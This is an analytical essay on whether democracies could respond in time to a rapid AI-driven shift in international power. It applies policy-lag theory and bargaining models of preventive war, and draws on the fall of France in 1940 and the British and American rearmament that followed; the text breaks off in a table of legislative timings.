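# Can Democracies Respond in Time to a Rapid AI-Driven Shift in Power?

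## Response lags and sudden shifts in power

The balance of power is the distribution among states of the means to defend themselves and coerce others, such as armed forces, money, industry, technology and allies. It usually shifts slowly because populations and economies grow slowly. When one state gains on its rivals, they can arm, look for allies or change their laws, but all of these take time. A government has to notice the change, agree on a response, pay for it and carry it out. These steps have often taken years in democracies, where a government needs the consent of parliament, often of coalition partners, and eventually of voters.

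A country can take years to respond to a shift in power that takes decades. If one country's economy grows two percentage points a year faster than another's, its relative size doubles in about 35 years. If the slower-growing country spends five years debating what to do, the ratio between the two economies grows by only about a tenth. If the ratio doubled every year instead, it would be 32 times as large after five years.

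Artificial intelligence (AI) is the reason to take the faster case seriously. A small number of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, expect the race between the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, to intensify. The question is whether democracies could respond in time if one country's lead in AI became decisive within months. This concerns the United States if China leads, and it concerns middle powers such as Germany, Japan and Britain whichever country leads. Middle powers have real economic or diplomatic weight but don't build the most capable models. A change in relative power that takes weeks or months is a *compressed power shift*. History has only partial precedents, such as the six weeks in which Germany defeated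 France in 1940 or the four years in which only the United States had nuclear weapons. No country has yet gained a decisive lead in AI this quickly, and whether one could is disputed.

### Three lags and a test

The terms for policy delays come from economists' work on how governments should respond to recessions. Milton Friedman, an American economist, won the Nobel Prize partly for his work on this problem (Forder and Monnery, *Why did Milton Friedman win the Nobel Prize?*). His 1948 paper, *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, divided the total delay of any corrective policy into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Friedman numbered these parts, and later textbooks named them. CCCOnline's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective* uses "recognition lag" for the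 time before policymakers become aware of a problem, which can be several months for a recession.

Carried over to a shift in power, the three lags are:

- The *recognition lag* runs from the start of the shift until those in charge accept that it is happening and that it matters.
- The *decision lag* runs from that point until a government has lawful authority and money to act.
- The *implementation lag* runs from the decision until forces, factories, laws or systems work as intended.

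Their sum is the *response lag*. Friedman divided the last two slightly differently. He counted the time needed to get public projects going as part of the delay before action, whereas here a government has decided once it has the authority and the money, and everything after that is implementation. This division seems more useful for military matters, since a parliament can vote to buy tanks in an afternoon and then wait years for them.

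Some of Friedman's observations about recessions also apply here. He noted that some policy tools can be used sooner than others. A central bank can buy or sell securities very promptly, a tax change takes considerably longer, and a change in government spending on goods and services takes longest to start, because even with advance planning a government can't increase spending overnight without waste. He guessed that the order is roughly reversed for the time between action and effect, so the tool that can be used soonest may take longest to work. He also noted that the recognition lag could in principle be negative, if someone forecast the trouble accurately and the government acted before it came, but he thought forecasters' record was too poor to rely on this. He preferred automatic rules, such as unemployment payments that rise in a slump without a new decision, because their recognition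 lag is zero.

The analogy is limited because a recession often ends by itself, but a rival's lead may not. Friedman worried that a late stimulus would arrive during the recovery and make matters worse, whereas a late response to a rival's lead may simply fail. The *response window* is the time during which a response can still prevent or offset the leader's advantage. A response is in time only if the three lags together are shorter than this window. Both the total lag and the window are measured from the start of the shift, even if no one has noticed it yet.

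Speeding up one stage may not be enough, because the test depends on the sum of the lags. Suppose a government needs six months to recognize a shift, six to decide and twelve to implement its response, and has a window of 16 months. Even if emergency powers and money set aside in advance eliminated the decision lag, the total would fall only from 24 months to 18, and the response would still come two months late.

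### What a two-year lag costs

The faster a lead grows, the more a given response lag matters. If a lead doubles every $T$ months and the response lag is $L$ months, the lead grows by a factor of $2^{L/T}$ before the response takes effect. With a two-year lag, a lead that doubles every 12 months grows fourfold, while one that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold.

The test also requires a point at which the lead becomes too large to counter. Nobody knows where that point is, but we can assume for illustration that it comes when the lead has grown 16-fold, which takes four doublings.

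| Doubling time of the lead | Growth during a two-year response lag | Response window (time to 16-fold) | Is a two-year reply in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2-fold | 96 months | Yes, with six years to spare |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 48 months | Yes, with two years to spare |
| 6 months | 16-fold | 24 months | No, it arrives as the window closes |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 16 months | No, by eight months |

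The timing depends less on the threshold of 16 than on the growth rate. Raising the threshold to 32 adds one doubling time to the window, which is four months at the fastest rate in the table, and the two-year response is still late. Halving the doubling time halves the window at any threshold. An observer who is badly wrong about how large a lead would be decisive can therefore still get the timing roughly right, but an error about the growth rate makes the whole estimate unreliable.

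All of this assumes that the lead compounds, which fast progress by the leader doesn't guarantee. If a leader and a follower both double their capability every four months, with the follower six months behind, then after two years each is 64 times as capable as before, and the leader is still ahead by the same factor of about 2.8. This ratio grows only if the leader improves faster than the follower. If the leader doubles every four months and the follower every 12, then over two years the leader gains 64-fold and the follower fourfold, so the lead grows 16-fold, doubling every six months. Rapid AI progress alone therefore doesn't show that anyone's lead is growing quickly.

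The example also assumes a constant rate, with no acceleration and no slowdown from shortages of chips or electricity. It leaves out copying, theft and purchase, which often let followers catch up more cheaply than leaders advanced. It treats a half-finished response as worth nothing. It equates a lead in AI with power, but a 64-fold lead on some measure of AI skill would not make an army 64 times as strong. The leader also needs time to turn software into military or economic strength, which would lengthen the window for a response by some unknown amount.

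### Why states answer too late

In international relations, *balancing* means building up one's own strength, or joining others, to counter a stronger or growing power. Threatened states often fail to balance, although structural realism predicts that they will. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, calls this failure *underbalancing*. His 2006 book of the same title divides it into failing to see a clear danger, not reacting to it, and, most typically, responding in "paltry and imprudent ways" (quoted in Resnick's 2007 review). Schweller attributes underbalancing to domestic politics, and his theory has four variables: whether a country's elites agree about the threat and how to respond (elite consensus), whether they hold together as a group (elite cohesion), whether the society holds together (social cohesion), and how easily the government or regime could fall. He tested the theory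 on Britain and France between the world wars, on France from 1877 to 1913, and on the war of 1864 to 1870 between Paraguay and Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay. He concluded that the states most likely to underbalance are fragmented ones whose leaders must worry about threats to their power at home.

Regime type is not one of the four variables in Schweller's theory of underbalancing, so by his reasoning a united democracy could respond faster than a dictatorship split into factions. The term "underbalancing" is best reserved for threats that a state could have met. If the window for responding is shorter than any response lag a government could have achieved, politicians are not to blame for balancing too late.

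Democracies do have three brakes of their own, or at least have them in a stronger form:

- Deliberation costs time because hearings, committee stages, votes and court challenges come before the authority to act, and because opponents may contest the threat itself, which prolongs recognition as well as decision.
- Budget cycles cost time because legislatures usually vote money once a year, so a need that appears just after the vote has to wait for the next budget or for a special bill.
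- Coalition politics costs time because each governing party can hold up the reply until it has won something in return, and a government that might fall over the issue has a reason to put it off.

Each of these delays has some value, because deliberation is how a democracy finds out that an alarm was false or that the proposed response would be worse than the threat.

### The commitment problem

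A state that sees a rival gaining power might try to negotiate a settlement while it is still strong. According to the theory of bargaining between states, a faster shift in power makes such a settlement harder to reach, even when neither side misjudges the other.

Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* starts from the premise that war destroys things, so there is always some division of the disputed goods that both sides would prefer to fighting. He gives two reasons why rational governments may still fail to agree on one. The first is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. The second is the *commitment problem*: a growing power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because no authority above states exists to hold it to the promise. Its rival therefore has a reason to act early. A war begun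 to stop a rival from becoming stronger, when no attack by that rival is imminent, is a *preventive war*. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as one. In Fearon's model of the commitment problem, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly, so better intelligence or franker diplomacy would not remove the problem.

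How fast does a shift have to be? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out a condition. Two states divide a territory that yields benefits in every period, and war destroys a fraction $d$ of those benefits. The rising state's chance of winning a war is about to go up by an amount $\Delta$. To buy peace today, the rising state must offer its rival at least what the rival could secure by fighting now. Part of that offer consists of future concessions, and once the rising state is stronger it will want to take them back. The rival can foresee this. If both sides care enough about the future, the rival prefers to fight at once when

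$$\Delta(1-d) > d.$$

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war destroys.

If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, then $d = 0.2$, and a shift becomes dangerous when it raises the rising state's chance of victory by more than 25 percentage points in one period. A jump of 40 points gives 0.32 on the left side of the condition, well above 0.2, so no peaceful bargain holds. If the same 40 points are spread evenly over eight periods, each five-point step gives 0.04. The condition is then never met, and the two sides can keep adjusting their bargain as power moves. Powell emphasizes shifts that are both large and rapid because the change per period must stay small for a peaceful bargain to hold.

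The model doesn't specify how long a period lasts. If a period is the time two governments need to reach a new settlement, response lags directly affect bargaining, because a longer lag means a larger shift in power per period. When power shifts by five points a quarter, governments that can renegotiate every three months face a series of five-point shifts, while governments that need two years face a single shift of 40 points.

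Balancing offers a way out, since a state that arms in time keeps $\Delta$ small. If its response lag is longer than the window, it can't arm in time and must either give way or attack early. A slow democracy may well be unwilling to fight a preventive war, in which case it will probably give way. A slow rival with fewer scruples would face the same choice, and if it attacked early, the target would be a democracy that leads in AI. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's reasoning to argue that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

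The theory may describe a danger that ordinary growth hardly ever produces. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that economic shifts of the required size and speed are "exceedingly rare". A new weapon or general technology could produce the danger without ordinary growth, which makes AI a candidate. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't remove other states' fear of its rise by limiting its own future power. States have done this by creating demilitarized zones or giving up weapons programs. It looks harder with AI because, as Vaynman and Volpe point out in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so checking a promise of restraint would mean looking deep into another country's military and economic secrets.

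### When a lead would be decisive

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others if it chose to. The definition concerns what the holder could do, so the leader's good intentions are no reassurance to a rival, and its behaviour may give no warning. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. A lead might compound during such a period because the leading country's systems would contribute more to AI research than a follower's weaker ones. Either could happen without the other. If followers copied each advance within weeks, an intelligence explosion would leave nobody dominant, and a country could in principle gain a decisive advantage from one weapon without an intelligence explosion.

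Fearon himself doubts that AI would give anyone such an advantage over a nuclear power. His chapter for Kreps and colleagues considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does valuable tasks at or above human level across a wide range of fields. He argues that AGI would enable neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear state nor a perfect defence against one. Nobody could test such a strike in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, randomized movements and systems cut off from any network. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear state. If he is right, Britain, France and the United States would never entirely lose the chance to protect their survival, though they could still respond too late on trade, influence and conventional war. Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons and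 would depend on an ally's willingness to use them.

Governments' beliefs may matter as much as whether he is right. Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, so fear alone that a rival is close to a disarming strike could prompt a preventive attack. Two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether speed makes this worse. Kreps sees the main danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states guess at each other's progress, and thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage, who forecast that by 2027 AI would be capable of most economically valuable work done on a computer, thinks the pace itself is the danger, because competitors neglect safety and security. Kreps's remedy has an obvious drawback for a government with a two-year response lag, since a faster race might shorten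 the recognition lag but would also shorten the window for responding.

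## France in May and June 1940

Germany defeated France in six weeks in May and June 1940. France was a democracy with one of the largest armies in the world, and it had been at war with Germany since September 1939, although the two had fought little on land. Germany attacked with about 136 divisions, and France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands together had about as many. The historian Ernest May argues in *Strange Victory* (2000) that the German forces were weaker than their opponents, even in tanks, and that Germany's top generals all thought the attack was a gamble at long odds.

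Delay explains France's defeat better than a shortage of men or weapons does. France's delays in building weapons before the war had different causes from its delays once the attack began.

### Aircraft orders and deliveries

French decisions to build more aircraft took a long time to carry out. According to Chapman's *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry* (1990), the industry delivered only 418 planes to the air force in 1937, down from 569 in 1936, and by the end of 1937 Germany was building aircraft six times as fast. On 15 January 1938 General Joseph Vuillemin, a leading air force commander, warned the air minister that in a war with Germany French aviation "would be crushed in a few days". On 15 March the council of France's highest civilian and military air officials approved Plan V, a program for nearly 5,000 modern warplanes. The council then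 agreed to aim to finish the program by April 1940, which meant raising output from about 50 planes a month to 330.

Aircraft output didn't rise for most of 1938, and official forecasts were too optimistic. The Evening Star's *French Aviation* (1938) reported that on 1 December Guy La Chambre, the new air minister, told a parliamentary committee that France would be producing 200 planes a month by January. Two months later he gave the January figure as 100 and promised 200 for April, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *French Warplanes* (1939). The industry still hadn't reached 200 in May.

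| Month | Warplanes a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1938 | about 50 | Chapman |
| November 1938 | 41 | Chapman |
| December 1938 | 73 | Wanganui Chronicle |
| January 1939 | 100 | Wanganui Chronicle |
| May 1939 | 176 | Chapman |
| Target under Plan V | 330 | Chapman |

(The November and May figures are deliveries and the minister's figures are production, so the series is only roughly consistent.)

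Eight months after the council approved Plan V, monthly deliveries were slightly lower than before. Many of the new models were still being designed in March 1938, and the factories lacked the tools to mass-produce them. Chapman puts spending on new plants and equipment at only 116 million francs in 1937, but by September 1939 the Air Ministry had distributed 2.3 billion. Albert Caquot, who took charge of the nationalized aircraft companies in September 1938, made each factory specialize. For the Morane 406 fighter, one plant built the tails, another built the wings, a third built the fuselages, and a fourth assembled the planes. By September 1939, about 18 months after the plan was approved, output was approaching the rate officials had wanted.

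More money could not remove every bottleneck. In the winter of 1938–39 Vuillemin, by then chief of the air force staff, opposed a larger program because he didn't have the crews to fly the planes, while La Chambre wanted new orders to prevent layoffs. Engines were also scarce. According to minutes of the French Senate (1939), senators who inspected the Hispano-Suiza engine works in October 1939 found it making barely 150 of its main fighter engine a month. The company promised 400 a month for May 1940, and one senator thought France would need 1,000 by June. Assembly at the Dewoitine aircraft company had fallen behind because the authorities had requisitioned its trucks. Buying abroad helped only a little at first. La Chambre sent a senator to Washington in January 1938 to buy up to 1,000 aircraft, but American neutrality law and the small size of the American industry limited him to 100.

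Politics had caused some of the delay before 1938. Chapman blames budgetary austerity above all. The Finance Ministry held up money parliament had already voted for aircraft, the Senate was unwilling to pay for a larger program, and the army high command wanted the air force mainly to support its troops. After the warning of January 1938, the decision took only two months. Germany attacked 26 months later. That was enough time to build most of the fighters France flew in the battle, but the best new one, the Dewoitine 520, was only beginning to reach the squadrons.

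Ordering the planes a year earlier would have helped but probably would not have been enough. According to HistoryNet, Germany had about 1,000 single-engine Messerschmitt 109 fighters for the campaign, while the Allies had fewer than 800 modern single-engine fighters. HistoryNet says this shortage was perhaps less important than many histories claim. More fighters could have increased German losses at the river crossings, but they would not have changed where Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, had sent his best divisions.

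### From the Meuse to Vichy

Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg on 10 May. General Maurice Gamelin expected the main attack to come through central Belgium, and he sent his best mobile forces and most of the British army north to meet it. These forces included the Seventh Army, which had been in reserve. General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, had opposed sending so much north, but Gamelin had overruled him. Meanwhile, seven German armoured divisions were driving through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills further south, towards the river Meuse.

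Gamelin began sending reserve divisions to the Meuse on 11 May. They travelled by rail only at night, for fear of German aircraft, and their commanders saw little need to hurry. French officers assumed the Germans would stop at the river for several days to bring up heavy artillery, as a French army would have done. The Germans used aircraft in place of much of that artillery and crossed in force on 13 May.

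A few German troops had crossed even earlier, at Houx in Belgium, before midnight on 12 May. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*, General Martin, the corps commander there, did not hear of it until seven the next morning, and General Corap, his army commander, did not understand how serious it was until the evening. The overall balance of forces meant little at the town of Sedan, where the main crossing took place, because the Germans had concentrated about 60,000 men and 771 tanks there against 20,000 French troops with 300 tanks.

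France had one good chance to counterattack at Sedan before the Germans could bring their tanks across the Meuse. On the evening of 13 May General Lafontaine, the local division commander, received infantry and tanks for the attack. He spent much of the night trying to confirm his orders with his corps commander, and his troops did not attack until after seven in the morning, by which time the first German tanks were crossing the bridge. Later that day General Flavigny arrived with stronger forces, including an armoured division. He hesitated, then spread his tanks out along a defensive line.

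On 14 May, the German tank commander Heinz Guderian turned west without waiting to secure his bridgehead. When Winston Churchill came to Paris on 16 May and asked where the strategic reserve was, Gamelin told him there was none. German tanks reached the Channel coast on 20 May, having covered about 230 kilometres in six days, and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

France changed commanders during the battle. Paul Reynaud, the prime minister, recalled General Maxime Weygand from Syria and appointed him to replace Gamelin on the evening of 19 May. That morning Gamelin had finally issued an instruction for attacks from north and south to cut through the narrow German corridor. Weygand suspended it, flew north on 21 May to assess the situation, and on 22 May presented a plan for much the same attack. France therefore lost about three days, during which German infantry marched up to strengthen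 the corridor. General Billotte, who was to coordinate the attack in the north, was fatally injured in a car accident on the night of 21 May.

It is unclear whether those three days affected the outcome. A small British force with 88 tanks attacked near Arras on 21 May and alarmed the German command, which suggests that a larger attack might have achieved something. But the Allied divisions in the north were already fighting on another front, and they might not have been able to carry out Gamelin's instruction even if Weygand had not cancelled it.

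The British and some of the French had escaped by sea from Dunkirk by 4 June. The Germans attacked southward on 5 June and entered Paris on 14 June. The French government had already left, and its ministers were arguing about whether to ask for an armistice or continue the war from North Africa. On 16 June the British cabinet proposed a union of the two countries, with common citizenship and a single war cabinet, to keep France in the war. General Charles de Gaulle read the text to Reynaud by telephone from London. Reynaud welcomed it, but most of his ministers did not, and he resigned that evening. His successor, Marshal Philippe Pétain, asked for terms within hours. French delegates signed the armistice with Germany on 22 June, and on 10 July the two chambers of parliament, meeting together at Vichy, voted 569 to 80 to give Pétain full powers to write a new constitution.

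### Methodical battle

The French army's doctrine, called *methodical battle*, helps explain why its orders came too late. French commanders wanted to control battles from above because they had concluded from the First World War that modern firepower made unplanned movement suicidal, and they doubted that conscripts with little training could improvise. As Small Wars Journal describes the doctrine, units moved obediently from one line on the map to the next on a strict timetable. Artillery supported each step, and units waited until the guns were ready again before taking the next one.

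Under this system a junior officer who saw something unexpected reported it and waited. His report went up through several headquarters, a senior commander decided what to do, and the orders went back down through the same headquarters before anyone moved. The recognition, decision and implementation lags were measured in hours. If the enemy was also moving on foot and waiting for artillery, the orders still fitted the situation when they arrived. But the German tanks were advancing nearly 40 kilometres a day, so an order based on day-old information would have sent troops to a place the tanks had already passed.

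Poor communications made this worse. Gamelin's command post had no radio, and he relied on personal visits and on messengers, who often had accidents, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Weygand Plan*. At Sedan, Lafontaine directed his division from about eight kilometres behind the town, and General Huntziger, the army commander, was about 45 kilometres back. German commanders stayed close to the fighting and could change their plans on the spot. Roncolato (1996) argues in *Won't Work Now* that the Germans could overrun French forces before the French reacted because methodical battle was rigid.

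The doctrine did succeed at Gembloux, in Belgium, in the same week. On 14 and 15 May, French infantry and artillery there stopped German armoured divisions that attacked them head-on. Intersec (2024) quotes the historian Jeffery Gunsburg, who considers Gembloux a "legitimate test" of whether the French army could withstand such an attack, and Don Alexander, who attributes the defeat on the Meuse to mistaken strategy rather than outdated tactics. The French eventually withdrew from Gembloux because the Germans had broken through further south. Methodical battle could apparently work when the Germans attacked where the French expected them, but it gave the French no good way to recover when the attack came elsewhere.

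### Rival explanations

Marc Bloch, a medieval historian, served as a captain on the staff of the French First Army and wrote *Strange Defeat* in the summer and autumn of 1940. He later joined the Resistance, and was murdered in 1944 after the Gestapo arrested and tortured him. Bloch blamed the defeat on slow thinking by French commanders. He concluded that French leaders were "incapable of thinking in terms of a new war," in the translation used by the essay *Strange defeat* (2022). He drew his examples from his own work in charge of fuel supplies. According to the review *Marc Bloch, ‘Strange Defeat’ (1944)*, officials rejected his fuel requests because a corner of the page was torn or the ink had run. Someone then had to drive back, fill in a new form and find officers to sign it while their troops were fighting.

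A reviewer of the book in The Spectator (1949) told a story that fits this explanation. A few years before the war, he had met French artillery officers testing new motorized howitzers that could travel at 40 kilometres an hour over any terrain. He asked one how many French generals could think at that speed. The officer replied that they would be lucky to find one who thought at five.

Bloch's evidence is first-hand but limited. He had no access to the archives, as Trinity College Dublin notes in its introduction to the text. He also saw the campaign from a headquarters staff, where paperwork would probably be prominent, and he could say little about how the German command worked.

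May, who had the archives of both sides, places the main failure earlier, in the Allies' misjudgment of Germany's intentions. The original German plan did aim at central Belgium, and on 10 January 1940 a German aircraft came down in Belgium with papers that confirmed it. Germany adopted the Ardennes plan in its final form on 24 February. French intelligence and the high command then had eleven weeks to notice that the main attack had moved, but they did not accept this until the Germans were across the Meuse. In a passage quoted in *America*'s review of *Strange Victory*, May also criticizes Gamelin for caring more about having well-equipped armies later than about having troops ready to fight with what they had. According to the *Publishers Weekly* review, the book rejects both moral decay and military ineffectiveness as causes of the defeat.

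The German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser gives more weight to chance and German improvisation. His book *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, first published in 1995 as the official German history of the campaign, shows that the German victory was not inevitable and that both countries had solid military systems, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's page on the book (2013). Germany had no finished doctrine of lightning war in 1940, and Frieser calls the campaign "an improvised but successful Blitzkrieg" (quoted in Weapons and Warfare). By turning west, Guderian partly took the decision away from the German high command. If he had obeyed a more cautious superior, the French might have had several more days.

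Luck can't be the whole explanation. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* objects that German tanks had radios because Guderian had insisted on them, and that French tanks were short of them. The radios didn't guarantee a breakthrough, but they let German crews exploit one much faster than French crews could have. Frieser's argument is more convincing about the outcome at Sedan, where a few hours made a large difference, than about why the Germans were usually the ones who gained those hours.

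The oldest explanation for the defeat is national decadence. HistoryNet attributes especially to British observers the view that the defeat was the logical outcome of two decades of divisive French politics. StrategyPage's *Strange Victory* describes a related belief that dispirited French soldiers had lost confidence in themselves and their leaders. Pétain's government had an obvious interest in blaming the Republic and put several of the Republic's leaders on trial at Riom in 1942. Part of the accusation was that the left-wing Popular Front government had ruined arms production with labour reforms such as the 40-hour week.

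The evidence for decadence is weak. About 124,000 French soldiers died in the six-week campaign and another 200,000 were wounded, and most units reportedly fought gallantly, according to BookPage. Some units at Sedan did panic, but so did soldiers in other armies under their first heavy bombing. Chapman found that Air Ministry investigations in early 1938 had seen no fall in factory workers' hourly output, and that the 40-hour week was not an important obstacle in most departments until mass production began late that year. Political division did delay funding for aircraft, but that does not show that the French had lost the will to defend themselves.

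Bloch's and May's accounts are largely compatible. May explains why the French army was in the wrong place on 10 May, and Bloch explains why it could not get to the right place afterwards. The first failure seems more important. The fighting at Gembloux suggests that even a slow army might have closed the gap if it had kept a strong reserve behind Sedan.

### The part that parliament played

Parliamentary deliberation caused almost none of the delay in those six weeks. Parliament had already given the government wide power to rule by decree during the war, and commanders did not need a vote to move a division or order a counterattack. General Lafontaine lost the night of 13 May seeking orders from another general. Gamelin had placed the reserves before the attack, and the army had chosen its own means of communication.

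Coalition politics did cause some delay. On 9 May, the day before the invasion, Reynaud tried to dismiss Gamelin. Édouard Daladier, the defence minister, defended him, and Reynaud could not easily govern without Daladier's party. The cabinet was about to break up when the Germans attacked, so everyone stayed in office, and Gamelin kept his command for ten more days. A commander appointed on 9 May would have inherited the same plan and positions, so the dispute probably did not change what happened on the Meuse. The delay might have mattered more on 15 or 16 May, when a replacement already in place could have organized the attack on the corridor several days sooner.

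Members of parliament sometimes saw problems before the army did. Warrior Maven's *This is the simple reason Nazi Germany smashed France* describes a parliamentary inspection of the defences at Sedan in March 1940, led by the deputy Pierre-Charles Taittinger. He warned that the defences were weak, but Huntziger, whose army held the sector, replied that it needed no urgent measures. The Senate had refused to finance a larger air force in 1937, but its defence committees later pressed the ministry into ordering 200 Dewoitine fighters. According to the French Senate's minutes, one senator complained that every engineer at the ministry seemed to have a favourite manufacturer.

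When parliament did take up the question of power in July, it handed its authority to Pétain in one day, but this did nothing to reverse the defeat.

France is therefore a poor example of a democracy that talked for too long while a rival grew stronger. By May 1940 it had declared war, mobilized its army and approved the funding, so most of the usual decision lag had already passed. It lost because its commanders recognized the attack late and then could not move their forces in time. The comparison with AI is also limited because Germany's material strength hardly changed in the spring of 1940. Its advantage came from using existing forces in a place and at a speed that the French did not expect. A lead in AI that grew over several months would probably leave more evidence than a secret plan of attack, but Gamelin's eleven weeks are a reason to doubt that commanders with a firm expectation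 would read that evidence correctly.

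## How Britain and the United States answered the defeat of France

France had six weeks, too little time to build anything or replace the troops it lost in Belgium. Britain and the United States, across the sea, had longer. By mid-May 1940 hardly anyone in London or Washington doubted that power in Europe was shifting fast, so the recognition lag was largely over and we can time the other two lags separately. The main decisions took between one day and about four months each. Most of the resulting ships and aircraft arrived two to four years later.

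### Britain in May 1940

Britain changed its government just as the attack began. On 7 and 8 May the House of Commons debated the failed British campaign in Norway. Neville Chamberlain's government won the vote by 281 to 200, but its majority of 81 was far below the usual 200 or more, and about 40 of its own supporters had voted against it. When Germany attacked in the west on the morning of 10 May, Chamberlain thought for a few hours that the emergency required him to stay, just as the French cabinet kept Gamelin. The Labour Party refused to serve under him, and Winston Churchill became prime minister that evening at the head of a coalition. The timing was partly luck, because the government might well have postponed the debate if it had been due a week later.

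On the afternoon of 22 May Clement Attlee, the Labour leader, brought the Emergency Powers Bill to the Commons, and by the end of the day both Houses had passed it and the king had given his assent. The government could now direct anyone to do any work and could take control of any property. Parliament could act so quickly partly because it was extending an act of August 1939, which it had also passed in a day. The earlier act let ministers govern by regulation but did not let them conscript workers. Ministers were much slower to use the new power over workers. Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour, preferred persuasion, and he did not tie workers to essential jobs or register women for war work on a large scale until the spring of 1941.

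The harder decision was whether to go on fighting. From 26 to 28 May, as the army retreated to Dunkirk, the five members of the War Cabinet met nine times. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wanted to find out through Italy what terms Germany would accept. He argued that Britain might get better terms before France left the war and German bombers hit the aircraft factories than three months later. Churchill expected Germany to demand the fleet and the naval bases, which would have left Britain unable to resist later demands. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem. On 28 May Churchill put his case to about 25 other ministers, who backed him strongly, and the War Cabinet dropped the idea of seeking terms without involving Parliament.

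In the air battle that summer, Britain relied mainly on decisions it had made years earlier. Its factories delivered 256 fighters in April 1940, 446 in June and 496 in July. The new Ministry of Aircraft Production helped by concentrating on a few types and speeding up repairs. But the Air Ministry had ordered its first Hurricane and Spitfire fighters in 1936, when it also began paying car makers to run extra aircraft factories. The chain of radar stations dated from the same period. If the government had started all this in May 1940, it would have had almost nothing ready by August.

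### Congress and the money

The United States had recognized the danger more slowly. Senator David Walsh (1944) recalled in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* that 28 senators and 100 representatives voted against enlarging the navy in 1938. Opponents in the Senate wanted concrete evidence that the country was exposed to attack, and some wanted a balanced budget first. In February 1939 the House voted 205 to 168 against spending $5 million on the harbour at Guam, an American island in the western Pacific. The vote shows how little alarm there was, although the money would not have made the island safe. The navy's chief estimated that even a modest defence would cost $80 million.

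President Franklin Roosevelt was still catching up too. On 14 May 1940, reporters asked him about building a navy for two oceans, and he called it "an entirely outmoded conception of naval defense". He objected partly to the phrase, because he thought a fleet had to be able to go anywhere. Nine weeks later he signed the bill known as the Two-Ocean Navy Act.

Roosevelt's requests to Congress grew as the Germans advanced. On 16 May he asked for $896 million at once, plus authority to sign $286 million of contracts for later payment. In the same speech, he said he would like the country to be able to make 50,000 planes a year (American Presidency Project). On 31 May he told Congress that the most obvious lesson of the war was the value of speed, and asked for $1.28 billion more. On 10 July he asked for another $4.85 billion. By the totals in his *Message to Congress on Appropriations for National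 Defense* (1940), he had requested about $7.3 billion in eight weeks, compared with the roughly $2 billion that his January budget had allotted to defence for the whole year.

Congress hardly argued about the principle. According to Voteview (1940), a database of roll-call votes, the House voted 392 to 1 for a bill to speed up defence on 24 May, eight days after the first message, and 402 to 1 for a bill for naval aircraft on 28 May. The Senate passed the defence bill by 80 to 0 on 11 June, and Roosevelt signed it on 2 July. Walsh describes an act of 28 June that let the navy negotiate contracts without competitive bidding, pay contractors in advance, and put military orders ahead of private ones. Acts like this one took a few weeks to decide on but saved more time than that in implementation.

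Congress took longer to act on taxes. On 22 June House and Senate negotiators presented a bill to raise about $1 billion a year, but they had removed a tax on excess profits. According to the Congressional Record (1940), Treasury experts said they needed about two months to draft a fair one. The chairman of the House tax committee recalled that Congress had written such a tax in haste around the time of the First World War and that years of trouble and litigation followed. This was a reasonable argument for waiting, but many manufacturers held off signing arms contracts that summer until they knew how the government would tax their profits and how quickly they could write off new plants. Congress settled both questions in an act that Roosevelt signed on 8 October.

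### The navy act and its predecessors

The naval program shows how much the fall of France changed what Congress would accept. On 12 March 1940, before the German attack, the House passed a smaller naval bill by 305 to 37, according to Voteview. The bill became law only on 14 June, the day the Germans entered Paris, and added 167,000 tons, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's text of the *Naval Expansion Act*.

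Three days later France asked for an armistice, and Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Naval Affairs Committee, introduced a bill for another 84 warships costing $1.2 billion, as the Auckland Star reported in *Bigger Navy and Army in U.S* (1940). The next day Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, asked the committee for a 70 percent increase costing $4 billion. The committee adopted his figure and added 75,000 tons of aircraft carriers, according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Vinson introduced the enlarged bill on 19 June. The House passed it on 22 June, the Senate passed an amended version on 10 July, and Roosevelt signed it on 19 July.

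That took 30 days. The Naval Act of 1938, which authorized an increase of about a fifth, took 74 days from introduction to signature, and the Naval Act of 1916, passed during the First World War, took 92. An air force program that Roosevelt requested on 12 January 1939 became law on 3 April, 81 days later, according to the dates in his *Request for Defense Appropriations* (1939). So the shock cut the usual time by more than half, or six to nine weeks, for a much larger program.

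These figures understate the full decision lag because they only include the time after a bill was introduced. Roosevelt signed the navy act 70 days after the German attack.

### Conscription, destroyers and Lend-Lease

Congress moved more slowly on measures that might draw the country into the war. The table below lists the main ones, with the two older navy acts for comparison.

| Measure | Start | End | Days |
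|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Powers Act (Britain) | Bill introduced 22 May 1940 | Law the same day | less than 1 |
| Two-Ocean Navy Act | Bill introduced 19 June 1940 | Signed 19 July 1940 | 30 |
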